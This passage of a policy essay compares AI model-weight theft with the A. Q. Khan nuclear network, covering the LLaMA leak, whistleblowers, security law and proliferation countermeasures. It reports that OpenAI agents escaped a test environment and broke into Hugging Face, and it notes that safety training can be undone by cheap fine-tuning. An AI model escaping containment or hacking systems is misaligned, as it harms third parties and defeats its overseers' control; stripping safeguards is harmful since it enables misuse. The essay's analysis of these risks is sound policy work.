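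Meta sent takedown notices asking websites, including the code-sharing site GitHub, to remove copies. It could also have refused further applicants, but it chose to keep approving researchers. It could not recall the copies people had already downloaded, find out who had them, or shut down BitTorrent, which has no central server. Within about a week a programmer, Georgi Gerganov, published software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. In June two American senators wrote to Meta's chief executive to criticise how little the company had done to prevent a leak. A month later Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

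The LLaMA leak is better evidence of how fast weights spread than of how much harm they do. LLaMA was not the most capable model of its time, and OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 less than two weeks after the link appeared. Meta's approval process was also light, but even a strict one would have made no difference after 3 March, because anyone with the link could download the weights.

### How long a state would keep a model to itself

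A state that stole a frontier model would probably not publish it, because that would give the model to the state's rivals and reveal the theft to the developer. Scher suggests that states which have already stolen algorithmic secrets might secure them to stop them spreading further. A model that a state steals secretly and guards could therefore end up in fewer hands than one leaked by a careless customer.

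That restraint can end. Khan offered centrifuge technology to Libya in January 1984, about nine years after he began sending it to Pakistan, and the first known sale came three years later. The Soviet Union agreed in October 1957 to give China a sample atomic bomb, 12 years after Fuchs had described the American one, but broke the promise in 1959. Two cases are too few to predict how long another state would wait before sharing what it stole. The wait may also be shorter for AI, because Pakistan and the Soviet Union first had to make the technology work, while a thief could pass on a stolen model immediately.

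A state that wants to keep the model to itself also depends on the people it trusts with it. To get much benefit from the model, the state would have to let its companies, laboratories or armed forces use it, and every organisation with a copy could lose it in the same ways the developer could. Pakistan gave Khan's laboratory wide autonomy, and Khan used it to sell centrifuge technology abroad.

The reasons for restraint also weaken as a technology ages. Khan began by selling the older type of centrifuge, which Pakistan was already replacing. A state with a better AI model might likewise give an ally the old one, or stop guarding it carefully. The significance of that would depend on how much the old model is still worth.

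### Why centrifuge designs last and models do not

Iran built its first enrichment centrifuges from the design Khan sold it, and in 2025, half a century after Khan left the Netherlands, it still had thousands of them installed. Urenco had long since moved on to much better machines. The old design remained useful because a uranium weapon still needs highly enriched uranium, and a machine that could produce it in 1975 can still produce it now.

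The weights of a frontier model don't wear out either. LLaMA can do everything in 2026 that it could do in 2023. But better models soon appear, and some are free. Meta released a better, free successor to LLaMA in under five months, and Scher estimates that open AI research is perhaps several months behind the frontier. A stolen model loses its advantage over open-weight models once one of them can do the same work. How much a thief can gain before then depends on how the thief uses it.

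A thief who uses a stolen model at once may benefit from even a short lead. Suppose open-weight models are six months behind. If the thief takes a model two months after its completion and needs another month to get it running, three months of advantage remain. That could be enough for a task such as finding software flaws, where the model is most useful before defenders have made their repairs. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical flaws in October 2026, which people began to call "Black October", as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. A thief who used those three months to break into a bank or a ministry would still have whatever they took after the advantage ended.

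A stolen model can also help the thief build the next one. To use invented figures, a laboratory that worked one and a half times as fast for six months would do nine months' work. Nobody knows how much faster a particular laboratory would become. The laboratory would keep the extra three months' progress after the stolen model was out of date, because that work would have gone into its own methods and models. The gain would be largest for a country with plenty of chips and weak models. The original developer would have had the same help earlier, so the theft would do more to help the thief catch up than to put it ahead.

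The theft of model weights would matter more if models could do AI research largely by themselves. Scher discusses 28 measures that could help governments check compliance with an international agreement to restrict AI research. One is to keep models that can automate this research from spreading, as a second line of defence in case someone develops them anyway. To automate the forbidden research, a group would need the weights of a capable enough model and unmonitored chips. If it already had the chips, the security of the weights would be the remaining barrier.

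Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can retrain the models to comply, sometimes at little cost. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten examples and less than 20 cents were enough to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older closed model. The experimenters used OpenAI's own service for customising models, so removing safeguards doesn't always require stealing the weights. But a developer can monitor such a service and close accounts, and it can do neither once a thief is running the model on computers the developer doesn't control.

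A stolen model holds its value most like a centrifuge when it is used to cause harm. A model that can give real help with making a biological weapon will still be able to do so ten years later. Its help with hacking should lose value sooner, because defenders keep repairing the flaws it can find. In both cases, the theft stops adding to the danger once someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model whose safeguards are just as easy to remove, because the danger would then exist even without the theft.

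### Whether open-weight models make protection pointless

Spending a fortune to guard a model's weights may not be worthwhile if a patient criminal can wait a few months and download something similar. This objection has become harder to dismiss as open-weight models have improved. CBS News reported in October 2026 that researchers think China's enthusiasm for these models is closing its gap with the United States. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, sees their popularity as a sign that developer-controlled safeguards can do little.

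Gomes adds that limiting access can backfire. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, so open weights are one of their few ways to get AI that they control. If governments restrict those models without offering an alternative, he expects people to turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unofficial tools that nobody supervises. But his argument is about models that developers would otherwise publish, so it is no reason to leave a closed model's weights poorly guarded.

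The main reply is that a few months can be valuable. Dangerous abilities will usually appear first in the leading closed models, and the delay before open-weight models match them gives everyone else time to prepare. The limited release of Mythos gave selected companies time to fix their software. If a criminal group had stolen the weights on the first day, those companies would have lost their head start. But the delay reduces harm only if people use it to prepare. If nobody had fixed anything, keeping Mythos secure would only have postponed the harm.

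The objection also depends on the gap staying the same size. Some open-weight developers have used distillation to keep up, and if they could also copy their rivals' weights and methods, the gap would presumably shrink. It could also widen if a company that has published its models so far decides that the next one is too dangerous or too valuable to give away, or if its government makes that decision. A free equivalent of a stolen closed model would then take much longer than a few months to appear.

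The objection is right about old models. Urenco's drawings from the 1970s were still worth guarding in 2025, but a developer gains little from guarding a model that free ones have overtaken, unless its weights would reveal a method that rivals still lack. The developer can concentrate its strictest protection on its newest models, including unreleased ones.

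## Warnings that organisations and governments did not act on

Several people tried to tell governments what Khan had been doing at FDO. If governments had known, they could have obstructed Pakistan's purchases in Europe much sooner.

An organisation can fail to respond to a theft in three ways, and the Dutch handling of Khan included all of them. It may not notice the theft, someone may notice but not tell the people who need to know, or the people who could act may know and decide not to. These failures can look the same from outside, because nothing happens, but they need different remedies. Closer monitoring, for example, does little for a company whose directors ignore the results.

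### Frits Veerman's warnings

Veerman, the colleague who refused to empty Khan's filing cabinet, was a technical photographer at FDO. In mid-1975 Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo to the minister, lists what officials accept as established about his warnings:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
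| 1975 | Veerman twice phones FDO's parent company anonymously and tells a director's secretary that he suspects a foreign colleague |
| 1976 | He tells his manager he is surprised that a foreign colleague sees material for which he himself needed vetting |
| September 1976 | He describes his suspicions in detail to the parent company's directors, with a BVD officer present |
| Mid-1977 | He shows FDO's directors a letter in which Khan asks him to photograph secret material |
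| October 1977 | FDO applies for permission to dismiss him, saying it has too little work |
| July 1978 | He loses his job |

By 1975 Veerman, an employee at FDO, had noticed Khan's suspicious behaviour, but the company had not. A secretary took Veerman's calls, and the ministry could not establish whether he had named Khan. He was also vague with his manager, because he knew that the manager got on well with Khan. Veerman told the police in 1980 that he had informed his managers while Khan was still at FDO, but the Dutch inquiry of 1979 dated his first warning to September 1976, nine months after Khan had left.

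By mid-1977 FDO's directors had seen Khan's letter. According to Veerman, one of them asked for it several times, said it would be dangerous for FDO if the police got hold of it, and suggested burning it. Veerman refused, and in 1979 he gave Khan's original letters to the BVD. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Beslissing op klacht*, a ruling on a complaint Veerman made shortly before his death, cites a 1980 police record that contains much the same story. The account comes from Veerman alone, but he gave it to two agencies within about three years of the event.

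In July 2020 the Dutch whistleblowers' authority found it plausible that Veerman's reports had led FDO to change his duties and then dismiss him, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Raak* (2020). The National Ombudsman had concluded in 1986 that the dismissal was not directly connected with what he told the BVD. The ombudsman examined the government's conduct, while the whistleblowers' authority examined FDO's, so both findings could be right if FDO was punishing him for what he had said inside the company.

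Veerman's claims about the government have less support. He said that the BVD and the police had questioned him about 30 times and pressed him to keep quiet, but the files record only three conversations with the BVD. *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the 'Islamic' nuclear bomb* (2016), an account by the Dutch Socialist Party, says the authorities arrested him and interrogated him for three days. The ministry found only a summons to testify on one day in February 1983, and the record of that hearing has disappeared along with the rest of Khan's court file. Veerman's son told an author that his father sometimes exaggerated.

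But the ministry's findings don't rule out pressure, because it was judging a security service it was responsible for, more than 40 years later and with many of the papers gone. Veerman died in February 2021. In January 2022 the minister expressed deep regret that recognition had taken so long, but refused compensation (Dutch Ministry of the Interior, *Integriteitsbeleid openbaar bestuur en politie*, 2022).

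### What the BVD did with Zondag's report

The clearest documented decision not to act concerns Slebos, Khan's Dutch supplier. On 25 April 1977 his former boss, Nico Zondag, spoke to a UCN security officer, with a BVD agent and an economics ministry official present. He said Slebos had asked Zondag's firm to work on a part meant for centrifuges, had shown him drawings that seemed to come from the Urenco project, and had been to Pakistan several times. The BVD considered investigating but decided that it was not "opportune", according to the secret Dutch report that Slijper and Mian quote.

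Zondag reported what he had noticed, and the right people heard him. The BVD had itself followed Khan less than two years earlier. Its reason for dropping the matter is not on record. VDT began shipping tubes to Pakistan five months before Zondag's statement and continued for more than two years after it.

Other evidence depends on personal recollection. Zondag remembered UCN's security staff asking why he didn't go to Pakistan with Slebos and grab his suitcase. A former security officer responsible for Khan at Almelo said he had reported Khan's odd questions to his superiors in The Hague, who told him to drop the matter. In his private notes, UCN's head of security, Piet Six Dijkstra, blamed the BVD and the economics ministry for the inaction, though he had an obvious interest in clearing UCN.

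### The silence towards Britain and Germany

The treaty that set up the centrifuge project required the Netherlands to report an apparent breach of security to the joint committee of the three governments, but the Dutch did not do so until 1979. Britain asked for a full report that April, after press allegations. The Dutch gave the committee interim findings in June and sent the full report to London, in confidence, in October. Lamont told Parliament that Britain had asked why the Dutch had not informed it earlier and had received "no satisfactory explanation" (Hansard).

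The Dutch had a duty to report an apparent breach, even without proof. By September 1976 the BVD had Veerman's detailed account as well as its own earlier suspicions, which was surely enough to warn the partners. The Dutch may not have understood what they knew. Margaret Thatcher's written answer in Hansard (1980) says the Dutch report examined how far officials had appreciated the significance of Khan's activities.

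Dalyell, the MP who pressed Lamont on the affair, guessed that certain people in the Netherlands had kept the secret out of embarrassment, because Dutch governments could fall over nuclear policy and nobody wanted to admit that the country had helped to spread the bomb. Some later evidence supports this. An official note on one of Slebos's deals in 1982 stressed the "necessity of avoiding unwanted publicity", and VPRO Argos reported in 2005 that the government had also kept from parliament, since 1979, how advanced the stolen technology was.

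FDO was also doing business with Khan when its director, by Veerman's account, wanted the letter burned. Its sales manager went to Pakistan in 1976, 1977 and 1979 on trips that Khan organised, and in 1979 the company received Pakistani orders worth 1.3 million guilders (about €600,000). The sales manager said he had consulted the BVD before and after every trip and had gone with its permission, to gather information. If so, the BVD may have tolerated the trade because it provided information.

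### What Lubbers said about the CIA

Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005) reports Ruud Lubbers's claim that the Dutch held off from acting against Khan in 1975, and again in 1986, because the CIA wanted to learn more about what he was doing. Lubbers, who was economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, recalled the American approach as "give us all the information, but don't detain him". He found it a bit strange that Khan could carry on, but considered it American business and not a Dutch responsibility.

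The story was public before Lubbers told it on the radio. The New York Times had reported two such requests the previous December, according to the Dutch campaign group Stop Wapenhandel. However, Lubbers could have been one of the newspaper's sources, and the dates differ from his. The newspaper and the Carnegie Endowment both put the first request in the late 1970s, and Carnegie puts the second in the early 1980s. The difference matters because the Dutch could have arrested Khan in 1975 before he left the country, but in the late 1970s they could only have caught him on a visit.

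Lubbers's claim is plausible but unproven. Neither government has published a document that confirms the requests, and Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report* says the US State Department declined to discuss "events long in the past". Richard Barlow, the CIA's main analyst of Pakistan's nuclear programme for years from the mid-1980s, remembered nearly the opposite of what Lubbers described. He said American diplomats constantly raised Slebos and Khan with the Dutch, who did nothing. Both men could be right if different parts of the American government wanted different things. Lubbers also had a reason to blame Washington, because his old ministry had known about the VDT deal from the start and let it continue.

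Slijper and Mian suggest that Pakistan's value as an ally against the Soviet Union was another American motive. This fits 1986, when the United States was supporting the Afghan resistance through Pakistan, but it fits 1975 poorly, because Soviet troops did not invade Afghanistan until December 1979.

Even if Lubbers was right, his claim explains only why the Dutch did not arrest Khan. They could have told Britain and Germany about him in confidence and kept watching him.

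### Watching instead of arresting

Leaving a suspect free can be reasonable. An arrest removes one person and warns everyone working with him, whereas following him can reveal his suppliers, his customers and how much they know. In 1975 the BVD also had no clear evidence of spying, so a prosecution might well have failed. Khan had been sending information to Pakistan since early that year, and an arrest in the autumn would not have recovered what he had already sent. Decades later, intelligence services infiltrated his network, and what they learned helped to end it.

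Watching Khan instead of stopping him allowed him to keep working. His network made its first known sale to Iran in 1987, a year after the second request Lubbers described, and operated for another 16 years. Watching also makes sense only if someone has decided at what point to intervene. Nobody has shown that the Dutch or the Americans had decided this in the 1970s.

An AI developer that suspects an employee or finds an intruder in its network faces a similar choice between acting at once and watching to learn more. If the intruder is not yet near the weights, watching briefly may show who is behind the attack and what else they have broken into. Once the intruder can reach the weights, waiting is much riskier than it was with Khan, because a single transfer could hand over the whole model. Watching someone who is training a copy on the model's answers is less risky, since each answer reveals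 only a little of what the model can do.

### OpenAI's forum breach and the Aschenbrenner memo

In early 2023, a hacker read OpenAI's internal forum and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. Executives told the staff and the board that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer data and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

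OpenAI noticed the breach and told its own staff, but not the authorities. That decision depended on a judgement about who the hacker was, which a company is badly placed to make alone. An intelligence service might have known more. The absence of customer data was also a poor measure of the damage, because researchers discuss algorithmic secrets with each other.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, later sent board members a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign states from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for alleged leaking. By his account, the leak was a planning document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He said in an interview that he had received a formal warning for taking the memo to the board, and that OpenAI told him when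 it fired him that the memo was a major reason.

OpenAI replied that his security concerns had not led to his departure. It disagreed with his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the 2023 breach and told the board about it before he joined. Only OpenAI's records could show why it fired him. The report in December 2026 that the company was at or just below SL3 suggests his general worry was reasonable, but he could still have broken a rule.

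### The Hugging Face attack and three dismissals

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring signs is a different failure from missing them, and the state will presumably need OpenAI's internal records to show which occurred. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations.

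OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the attack. At the start of October it dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on that investigation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, adds that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. The three replied with social media posts and an open letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and their cases differ:

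- *Tomek Korbak* was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. He says the company told him, orally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still working out its policies for the investigation as it went along.
- *Jasmine Wang* says the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. The executive had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.
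- *Mikita Balesni* was working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models possible to monitor. He says that senior people supported this and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

They also deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to a news site. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they fear OpenAI will retreat from a recent safety commitment, which OpenAI denies. The letter says chief executive Sam Altman promised in September to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.

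The researchers are describing their own conduct, and OpenAI has published no evidence against them, so an outsider can't tell who is right. Veerman's case is a reason not to accept an employer's explanation too readily, but it does not show that OpenAI's is false. The dismissals could discourage warnings even if OpenAI had good grounds. Colleagues who don't know why the three were dismissed may decide it is safest to say nothing to outsiders, or to managers.

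### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the law counts the theft of weights as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Developers would therefore probably not have to report a state that copied a model and quietly kept it, or a repeat of the 2023 forum breach.

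The European Union's rules come closer to covering theft. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and the act's accompanying voluntary code of practice classifies the copying of weights as a serious security breach. Companies that sign the code agree to send a first report within five days of learning of such a breach. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

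SB 53 also bars developers from punishing some whistleblowers for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must publish their methods for securing unreleased weights and follow them, so an employee can report a company that breaks its own rules. However, the protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. A photographer like Veerman or a supplier's employee like Zondag would probably not qualify. The protection also does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

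Older whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but weak security at an AI company may be legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues for a federal AI whistleblower law, which Congress was still considering in August 2026. It cites the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

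### Keeping secrets and raising concerns

A developer that restricts information also reduces the number of people who can notice a problem. Veerman had needed vetting to see the same material as Khan, so he realised that Khan was seeing too much. Employees who do not know what their colleagues are allowed to read cannot notice this. Access logs can partly make up for the loss if someone reviews them.

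A warning can also be hard to distinguish from a leak. A person who wants an outsider to take a concern seriously may have to share something confidential, and the employer's records will then show an employee sending restricted material out of the company. Some concerns can be raised with very little confidential information. An employee can report that nobody reads the access logs without describing how the company trains its models, though even a list of security weaknesses would be useful to a thief. An outside investigation such as METR's requires much more confidential information, because the investigators have to see what happened.

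Much of the conflict arises because employees have to guess what they may share and with whom. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would also help the company, since an employee who ignored them could no longer claim to have followed normal practice. The permitted recipients should include someone outside the chain of command. Otherwise, an employee with a concern about a director would have to report it to that director's subordinates.

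Veerman and Zondag both reached the security service, so having a way to report was not enough in their cases. SB 53 requires large developers to have a channel for anonymous internal reports, give whoever files a report monthly updates on the investigation, and inform their officers and directors of reports at least every quarter. Such a rule would have left a dated record of what FDO's directors knew, though it would not have forced the company to act on Khan's letter.

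## Which countermeasures slowed nuclear proliferation

Governments eventually acted against Khan's network, as they had against several other weapons programmes. Whether their measures worked depends on whether success means preventing a state from getting the bomb, delaying it, making the attempt more expensive, or exposing it so that other governments can respond. Prevention is the hardest to show, because a country without a bomb may never have wanted one.

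Delay is easier to show, and it is more valuable than it sounds. New Paradigms Forum's *Remarks at the American Academy for Strategic Education* compares it to medicine, which nobody considers a failure just because doctors can't prevent death forever. But a delay helps only if something else changes in the meantime, such as a country's leaders or enemies. In the 1980s, Argentina and Brazil were both developing enrichment outside international inspection. Neither had a bomb by the time civilian governments replaced their military ones, and in 1991 the two countries agreed to inspect each other's plants.

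### Supplier controls

Export controls block a buyer's quickest option, which is to order the right equipment from the best manufacturer. A determined buyer can usually still turn to brokers, second-rate goods or its own workshops. Political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch's study of these secondary effects, *Frustration and Delay* (2019), found that controls slowed weapons programmes even when they did not stop them.

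Perhaps the best example is France's 1976 agreement to supply Pakistan with a plant for separating plutonium, which France cancelled in 1978 under American pressure. Pakistan did not produce plutonium for weapons until 1998, according to a chronology in Koch's doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs* (2014). However, Pakistan still had its centrifuges. It decided to speed up its programme in 1975 and again in 1977, and produced highly enriched uranium in 1983. The eight years from 1975 to 1983 were a long time for a country with Urenco's designs and a list of Urenco's suppliers, but ordinary engineering problems caused some of the delay, and nobody can say how much of it refused export licences caused.

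Controls also made the technology more expensive, because Libya could order an enrichment plant only from Khan. Salisbury notes in his RUSI commentary that some of what Khan sold was so poorly made that he had to send replacements.

Kemp's history of centrifuge programmes found that most had needed little outside help, and he thinks governments rely far too much on controls. He told MIT News that controls half a century old "cannot possibly hold up forever". He also says a secret centrifuge plant is extremely hard to detect, so a state that builds its own machines may evade both detection and export controls. He wants governments to focus on reducing states' desire for the bomb, by easing the threats they face and making nuclear weapons a source of shame instead of prestige. The American National Academies drew a milder conclusion, that technical controls alone can delay a state but not prevent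 it from getting a weapon.

Koch's and Kemp's findings are compatible because Kemp asked whether controls could stop a competent, determined state from building a basic centrifuge, while Koch asked how controls affected programmes while they were under way. They differ more over how valuable a delay is. Kemp accepts that technical barriers can make the problems of a badly run programme worse. Controls are therefore most useful against a country like Libya, which had money and a motive but had to buy nearly everything, and least useful against a country like Sweden, which could build centrifuges itself and then chose not to build a bomb.

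The strongest objection is that a control needs every important supplier to cooperate, since a buyer needs only one that will sell. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites a count of between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list. Governments also have to keep cooperating for decades, and the nuclear record on this is fairly good. CISSM (2023), a research centre at the University of Maryland, compares nuclear controls, on which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together, with the Western embargo on advanced conventional arms for the communist countries. The nuclear controls were weaker than some people wanted, but they were more durable than the embargo and achieved more.

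### Inspections before and after Iraq

A state that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons declared its nuclear material and where it was kept, and IAEA inspectors originally checked only that none of it had gone missing. These checks make it risky to take uranium or plutonium from a civilian plant, but they do little to reveal a plant that the state has never declared.

Iraq exploited that gap. Inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material in the 1980s and reported nothing wrong. Its secret weapons programme came to light only after its defeat in 1991, when the UN Security Council let inspectors search the whole country. Part of the programme was at Tuwaitha, the research centre they had been visiting. In the following years the IAEA also discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly separated plutonium.

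The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement whose standard text it approved in 1997. States that accept it must declare much more, including factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take dust samples, which a laboratory can test for traces of enriched uranium. A government that wants to cheat therefore has to hide its workshops and suppliers as well as its uranium.

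Sampling helped inspectors disprove Iran's account of its centrifuge program, but they did not discover the enrichment site at Natanz themselves. An Iranian opposition group revealed it in 2002, so the inspectors knew where to look. In 2003 they found particles of highly enriched uranium on centrifuge equipment that Iran said it had made itself. Iran then admitted that it had imported parts, and the particles helped to connect those parts to Pakistan.

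Inspection also depends on consent. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risks for Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that 140 states have voluntarily brought the protocol into force. Libya had not accepted the protocol when it was buying from Khan, and the IAEA knew nothing of its centrifuge purchases until Libya gave them up. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021. Robichaud thinks a patient cheater is likely to succeed, since the treaty lets a state enrich uranium for peaceful purposes and come very close to a bomb without breaking any rule.

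Inspections may be part of the reason some states stop short of building a bomb. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, call this strategy "hedging" and expect more of it when detection is strong. In their view, inspections and national intelligence kept the odds of undetected proliferation low for much of the period since the Cold War. Inspectors and intelligence agencies focus on the production of uranium and plutonium because a state can assemble the weapon itself in a small laboratory without being noticed.

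### Spies in the network and the BBC China

On 5 February 2004 George Tenet, the director of the CIA, disclosed that American and British spies had penetrated Khan's network "through a series of daring operations over several years". According to VOA, he said they had pieced together a picture of its scientists, front companies, finances and factories. Tenet's speech, *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, mainly defended the CIA against criticism of its work on Iraq, so he had good reason to mention a success. O'Clery reports in *CIA claims it knew of Pakistan network* that Pakistan's president pardoned Khan the same day.

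Intelligence of this kind is hard to use because confronting a government with it may reveal the source. Seizing cargo avoids some of that difficulty. In autumn 2003, American and British intelligence learned that the BBC China, a German-owned freighter, was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. Germany's government and the shipping company helped divert the ship, and an American naval vessel escorted it to port, according to DW. It stopped at Taranto, in southern Italy, on 4 October. The captain received a list of container numbers, and American military lorries took five containers to a guarded warehouse. The parts were not on the manifest, and the ship had been less than two days from Libya.

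The two governments kept the seizure secret at first. Salisbury explains that the seizure let them show Libya and Pakistan how much they knew without exposing all of their sources. It also gave police in other countries something to investigate. Mail & Guardian's *SA's nuclear bazaar* (2006) reports that someone in South Africa allegedly received a frantic text message that read "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all". But the uranium-handling system that Meyer's company had built survived, and South African police found it in a raid. Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* traces the raid directly to the seizure.

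Intelligence work was the most clearly successful measure against the Khan network. The Butler Review, a British inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, called the network's dismantlement "a remarkable tribute" to those responsible (The Independent printed its conclusions). An article in a CIA journal counts Khan and Libya among the cases that British intelligence handled well.

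However, the seizure came only after three earlier shipments from the Malaysian factory had got through. After it, a container of parts from Turkey still went unnoticed and reached Libya through Dubai in March 2004, four months after UN inspections in Libya had begun. Libya reported the container to the IAEA. Albright, quoted in Business Recorder (2004), called it a shining example of the "failure of export controls". The intelligence was also incomplete, since spies who had spent years inside the network did not know about every order.

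Officials then gave some of the credit to the wrong policy. In May 2003, President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which countries cooperate to stop suspicious cargoes. His administration repeatedly named the interception of the BBC China as the initiative's great achievement. John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time of the interception, said the operation was "separate" and had come out of earlier work on Khan. *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* (Boese, 2005) points out that Germany and other countries had stopped such cargoes before the initiative existed, and that it gave them no new legal powers. The initiative may have made cooperation faster, but the hard part of stopping the BBC China was knowing which five containers to open, which required people inside the network.

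### What moved Libya

On 19 December 2003, two and a half months after the seizure, Libya publicly renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, said the seizure had played a "major, perhaps dispositive role". Others have credited the invasion of Iraq that March, or Gaddafi's wish to end Libya's economic isolation.

HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya’s hand* reports that secret talks about Libya's weapons had begun six months before the seizure, so the seizure cannot explain why Libya started talking. Martin Indyk, an American official who had negotiated with Libya in 1999, later wrote that it had offered to give up its weapons programmes that year. The United States wanted to settle the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, first. Libya accepted responsibility for the bombing in August 2003,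 and the UN lifted its sanctions in September. American sanctions remained, and Libya needed foreign investment in its oilfields.

The seizure better explains why the talks suddenly sped up. Libya had not set a date for American and British experts to visit its weapons sites before the seizure, but they were in the country within about two weeks of it. Gaddafi could no longer give up his chemical weapons and secretly keep the centrifuges, if that had been his plan.

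The cargo could have been on its way even if Libya was negotiating in good faith. It had been ordered three years earlier, and a container of parts still arrived in March 2004, after Libya had given up the programme. The larger purchases are stronger evidence against an early change of heart, because Libya ordered thousands of centrifuges after the offer that Indyk described.

Sanctions and diplomacy therefore probably led Libya to negotiate, and the seizure made it harder for Libya to withhold anything. The effect of the Iraq war is hardest to judge. The war may have frightened Gaddafi, but the sanctions had already given him a reason to negotiate, and his officials had made a similar offer four years before the invasion. He also had less to give up than a government with a working plant.

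### Sabotage

A government that discovers a secret supply line can also tamper with the goods moving through it. In 2008 the New York Times reported that the CIA had recruited the Tinners and that some of the equipment reaching Iran and Libya had been sabotaged. Neither the American nor the Swiss government has published a full account. Stuxnet, the best-known later case, was a computer worm and did not rely on supplied equipment. It is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, and it damaged an estimated 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in about 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them fairly quickly.

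Sabotage can delay a programme without an invasion or a public accusation, and it may make engineers distrust everything they have bought. But its success is unusually hard to measure, because centrifuges often break without sabotage and both sides have reasons to mislead the public about the cause.

A customer who finds the fault may also end up with usable equipment or information, because the supplier has to deliver something. The journalist James Risen reported in 2006 that the CIA had used a Russian scientist to pass Iran a deliberately flawed weapon design, and that the scientist had noticed a fault in it. The CIA rejected Risen's claim that the operation was botched. An undiscovered fault could also cause an accident. Stuxnet carried another risk, because it spread to many thousands of computers outside Iran, where security researchers took it apart and published what they learned.

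### What happened to Khan's partners

The seizure gave prosecutors in several countries a case, but few of the people they pursued went back to prison after a verdict.

| Person | Country | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan | Pakistan | Pardoned in February 2004, then under house arrest until 2009; never tried |
| B. S. A. Tahir, the network's manager | Malaysia | Detained without trial from 2004 to 2008 |
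| Gerhard Wisser, who arranged the South African work | South Africa | Pleaded guilty in 2007; an 18-year sentence, suspended |
| Johan Meyer, whose company built the equipment | South Africa | Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2004 and he became a witness |
| Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer | Germany | First trial collapsed in 2006; sentenced in 2008 to five and a half years |
| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Two years, suspended, in 2012 |
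| Marco and Urs Tinner | Switzerland | 41 and 50 months in 2012, which time in custody had already covered |

The sentences were light partly because the best evidence often belonged to intelligence services, which did not want to discuss it in court. The Swiss cabinet also ordered the destruction of the Tinner files and refused to let prosecutors pursue the family over its work for the CIA. The Tinner case eventually ended in a plea bargain.

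Each defendant had also supplied only part of a plant, so prosecutors had to show what that person knew about the whole. They usually charged defendants with breaching export law, for which courts tended to give short sentences. Witnesses such as Meyer could explain how the parts fitted together, but they wanted something in return. Pakistan was lenient because Khan was a national hero and a trial might have revealed what its generals knew.

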